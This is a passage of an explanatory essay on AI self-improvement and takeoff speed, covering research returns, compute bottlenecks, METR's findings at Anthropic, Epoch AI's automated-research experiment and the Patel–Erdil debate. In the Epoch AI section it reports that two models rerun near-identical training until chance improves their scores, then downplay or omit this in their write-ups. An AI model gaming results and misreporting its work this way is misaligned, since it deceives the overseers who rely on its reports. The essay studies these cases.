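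People sometimes cite these findings as evidence that AI's self-improvement will fade. But falling research productivity doesn't by itself mean that r is below 1. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year on a logarithmic scale and research effort by about 7 percent, so r was about 5. Their figures for the whole economy imply an r of only about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, yet a loop with the returns of the chip industry would speed up and one with the returns of the whole economy would slow down. (The chip industry did not become such a loop, because doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of chip researchers.)

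AI software therefore needs its own estimate. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It estimated r at 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Allowing for this and other uncertainties, it gave about a 60 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one.

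The probabilities are informed guesses, and the range for r is wide enough to include both a slowdown and a very rapid acceleration. The history of other industries can't narrow that range much, because Bloom and colleagues found very different returns in different fields.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that combines the two inputs:

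software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If computing power stays fixed, doubling the amount of AI labour raises the pace of research by only 46 percent. Acceleration also requires a higher r, above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. An r of 1.2 measured in a field where labour and computing power had grown together would not be enough for research to accelerate.

The weights in the model are assumptions. A more capable AI might get more research out of a fixed stock of chips by choosing its experiments better, learning more from small ones or stopping the hopeless ones early. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and any researcher, however clever, may need an expensive training run to find out which.

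METR's investigation of Anthropic offers some evidence on how strong the feedback already is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies.

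To double overall progress, AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains why in three steps.

1. AI improves through better software and through larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, software has to make up the whole difference, so it must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.
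2. Software research needs both labour and computing power. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't increase, labour has to grow by the square of the gain, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep going at the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is 10 times.

Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is strikingly close to Cotra's figure. This agreement isn't strong evidence, because people can easily misjudge their own productivity and Cotra's figure depends on her assumptions about computing power.

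Tadepalli disputes that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli estimates that counting this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. If computing power for research had risen as much as labour in Cotra's second step, each would have needed to rise only two- to threefold.

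The comparison with older industries depends on which account is right. A loop that runs through software alone could speed up within a company's existing data centres, but one that also requires more chips would have to wait for ordinary industries to make, finance and power them. Outside readers can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

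### Who gains from the feedback

Self-improvement could also change which company wins. In Christensen's account, an entrant, such as a maker of small disk drives, catches up because its product improves faster than customers' needs grow, and being ahead doesn't help the incumbent improve faster. If the company with the best AI can use it to do the best AI research, being ahead does make it improve faster, and a rival that starts out worse may fall further behind.

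This advantage is largest when a company keeps its best model to itself. Once it sells access, rivals can use the model in their own research, and once an equally good open-weight model appears, anyone can. Rivals may also steal the model. In the November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that the leading companies should pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligent system while AI was rapidly improving itself, leaving the companies unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

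### Tests of AI as an independent researcher

For progress to continue without people, AI has to find good ideas as well as carry out instructions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested this. The researchers took a recent paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent their own method that would beat the paper's strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

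GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent, but its method made training considerably slower and seems to have come from earlier work that Sol had access to. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and noted in their own records that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

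Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. A model can therefore have trouble carrying out an idea even when the idea was in its training data.

The experiment is a limited measure of how far AI is from replacing researchers. It covers a single discovery, which Epoch AI picked because it had worked. Most human researchers, given the same question and budget, might not have found anything as good. To compare the models with people, Epoch AI would need to give the task to people who had not seen the paper either.

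In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to investigate them. The papers' own authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. Still, the method tests open-ended research, whereas *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks for AI research mostly consist of narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

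These failures are compatible with AI greatly speeding up research at Anthropic, where people can choose the questions and check the answers while AI does most of the work in between. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Under the formula for partial automation, research could go only about 1.35 times as fast even if that work had taken no human time. Most of any larger gain must come from AI's help with work that people still lead, or from more computing power. The rise over those six months matters more for takeoff than the 26 percent itself, because it suggests that the share of work still depending on people could shrink quickly.

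### Patel and Erdil

Until mid-2026, Dwarkesh Patel believed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this would compress so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

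The argument rests mainly on AI's record in mathematics, where it has solved famous problems by being extremely persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, but has not shown much ability to ask deep new questions. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, since mathematicians want to understand as well as to prove. AI companies have simpler aims, and if a new recipe makes training cheaper or the resulting model smarter, they can use it without knowing why it works.

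Patel's example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because other researchers had already identified many of its components. If so, an AI that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it first. The example also fits Yudkowsky's view that a valuable discovery can go unnoticed even in a field with many researchers. But discoveries that combine known ideas are the most likely to run out. An AI that combined existing methods much faster than people do might make several years of progress early and then have much more trouble finding the next useful combination.

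Epoch AI's experiment shows another difference between the two fields. A computer can check a proof cheaply, and chance doesn't affect the result. A training method has to be tested in experiments that cost money and give slightly different results each time. That variation is how both models were able to report improvements they had not made. Repeating the tests would reduce the problem, but it would take more computing power, which is the input most likely to be scarce.

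Patel also cites evidence that AI companies are quickly changing how they work. Between early summer and the end of August 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 a day of AI coding work to more than $7,000. These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, not how much they gained from it, though a company would be unlikely to keep spending this much without some benefit.

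Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a conversation with Patel and Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI keeps finding ways to make faster progress with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world, until about ten years of progress has happened in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years, because he thinks the evidence so far can't support high confidence. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

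Erdil expects progress to continue. His median date for full automation is 2040, and he predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agree that even a 20 percent chance is high enough that governments need a plan.

Their disagreement is about what happens to the returns when computing power stops growing. Nobody has yet observed this at a leading AI company, because Anthropic and its rivals have kept adding chips as their research has sped up. One of these companies could learn more by holding a research team's computing power constant for several months, giving the team successively better models, and measuring whether its rate of discovery kept rising.
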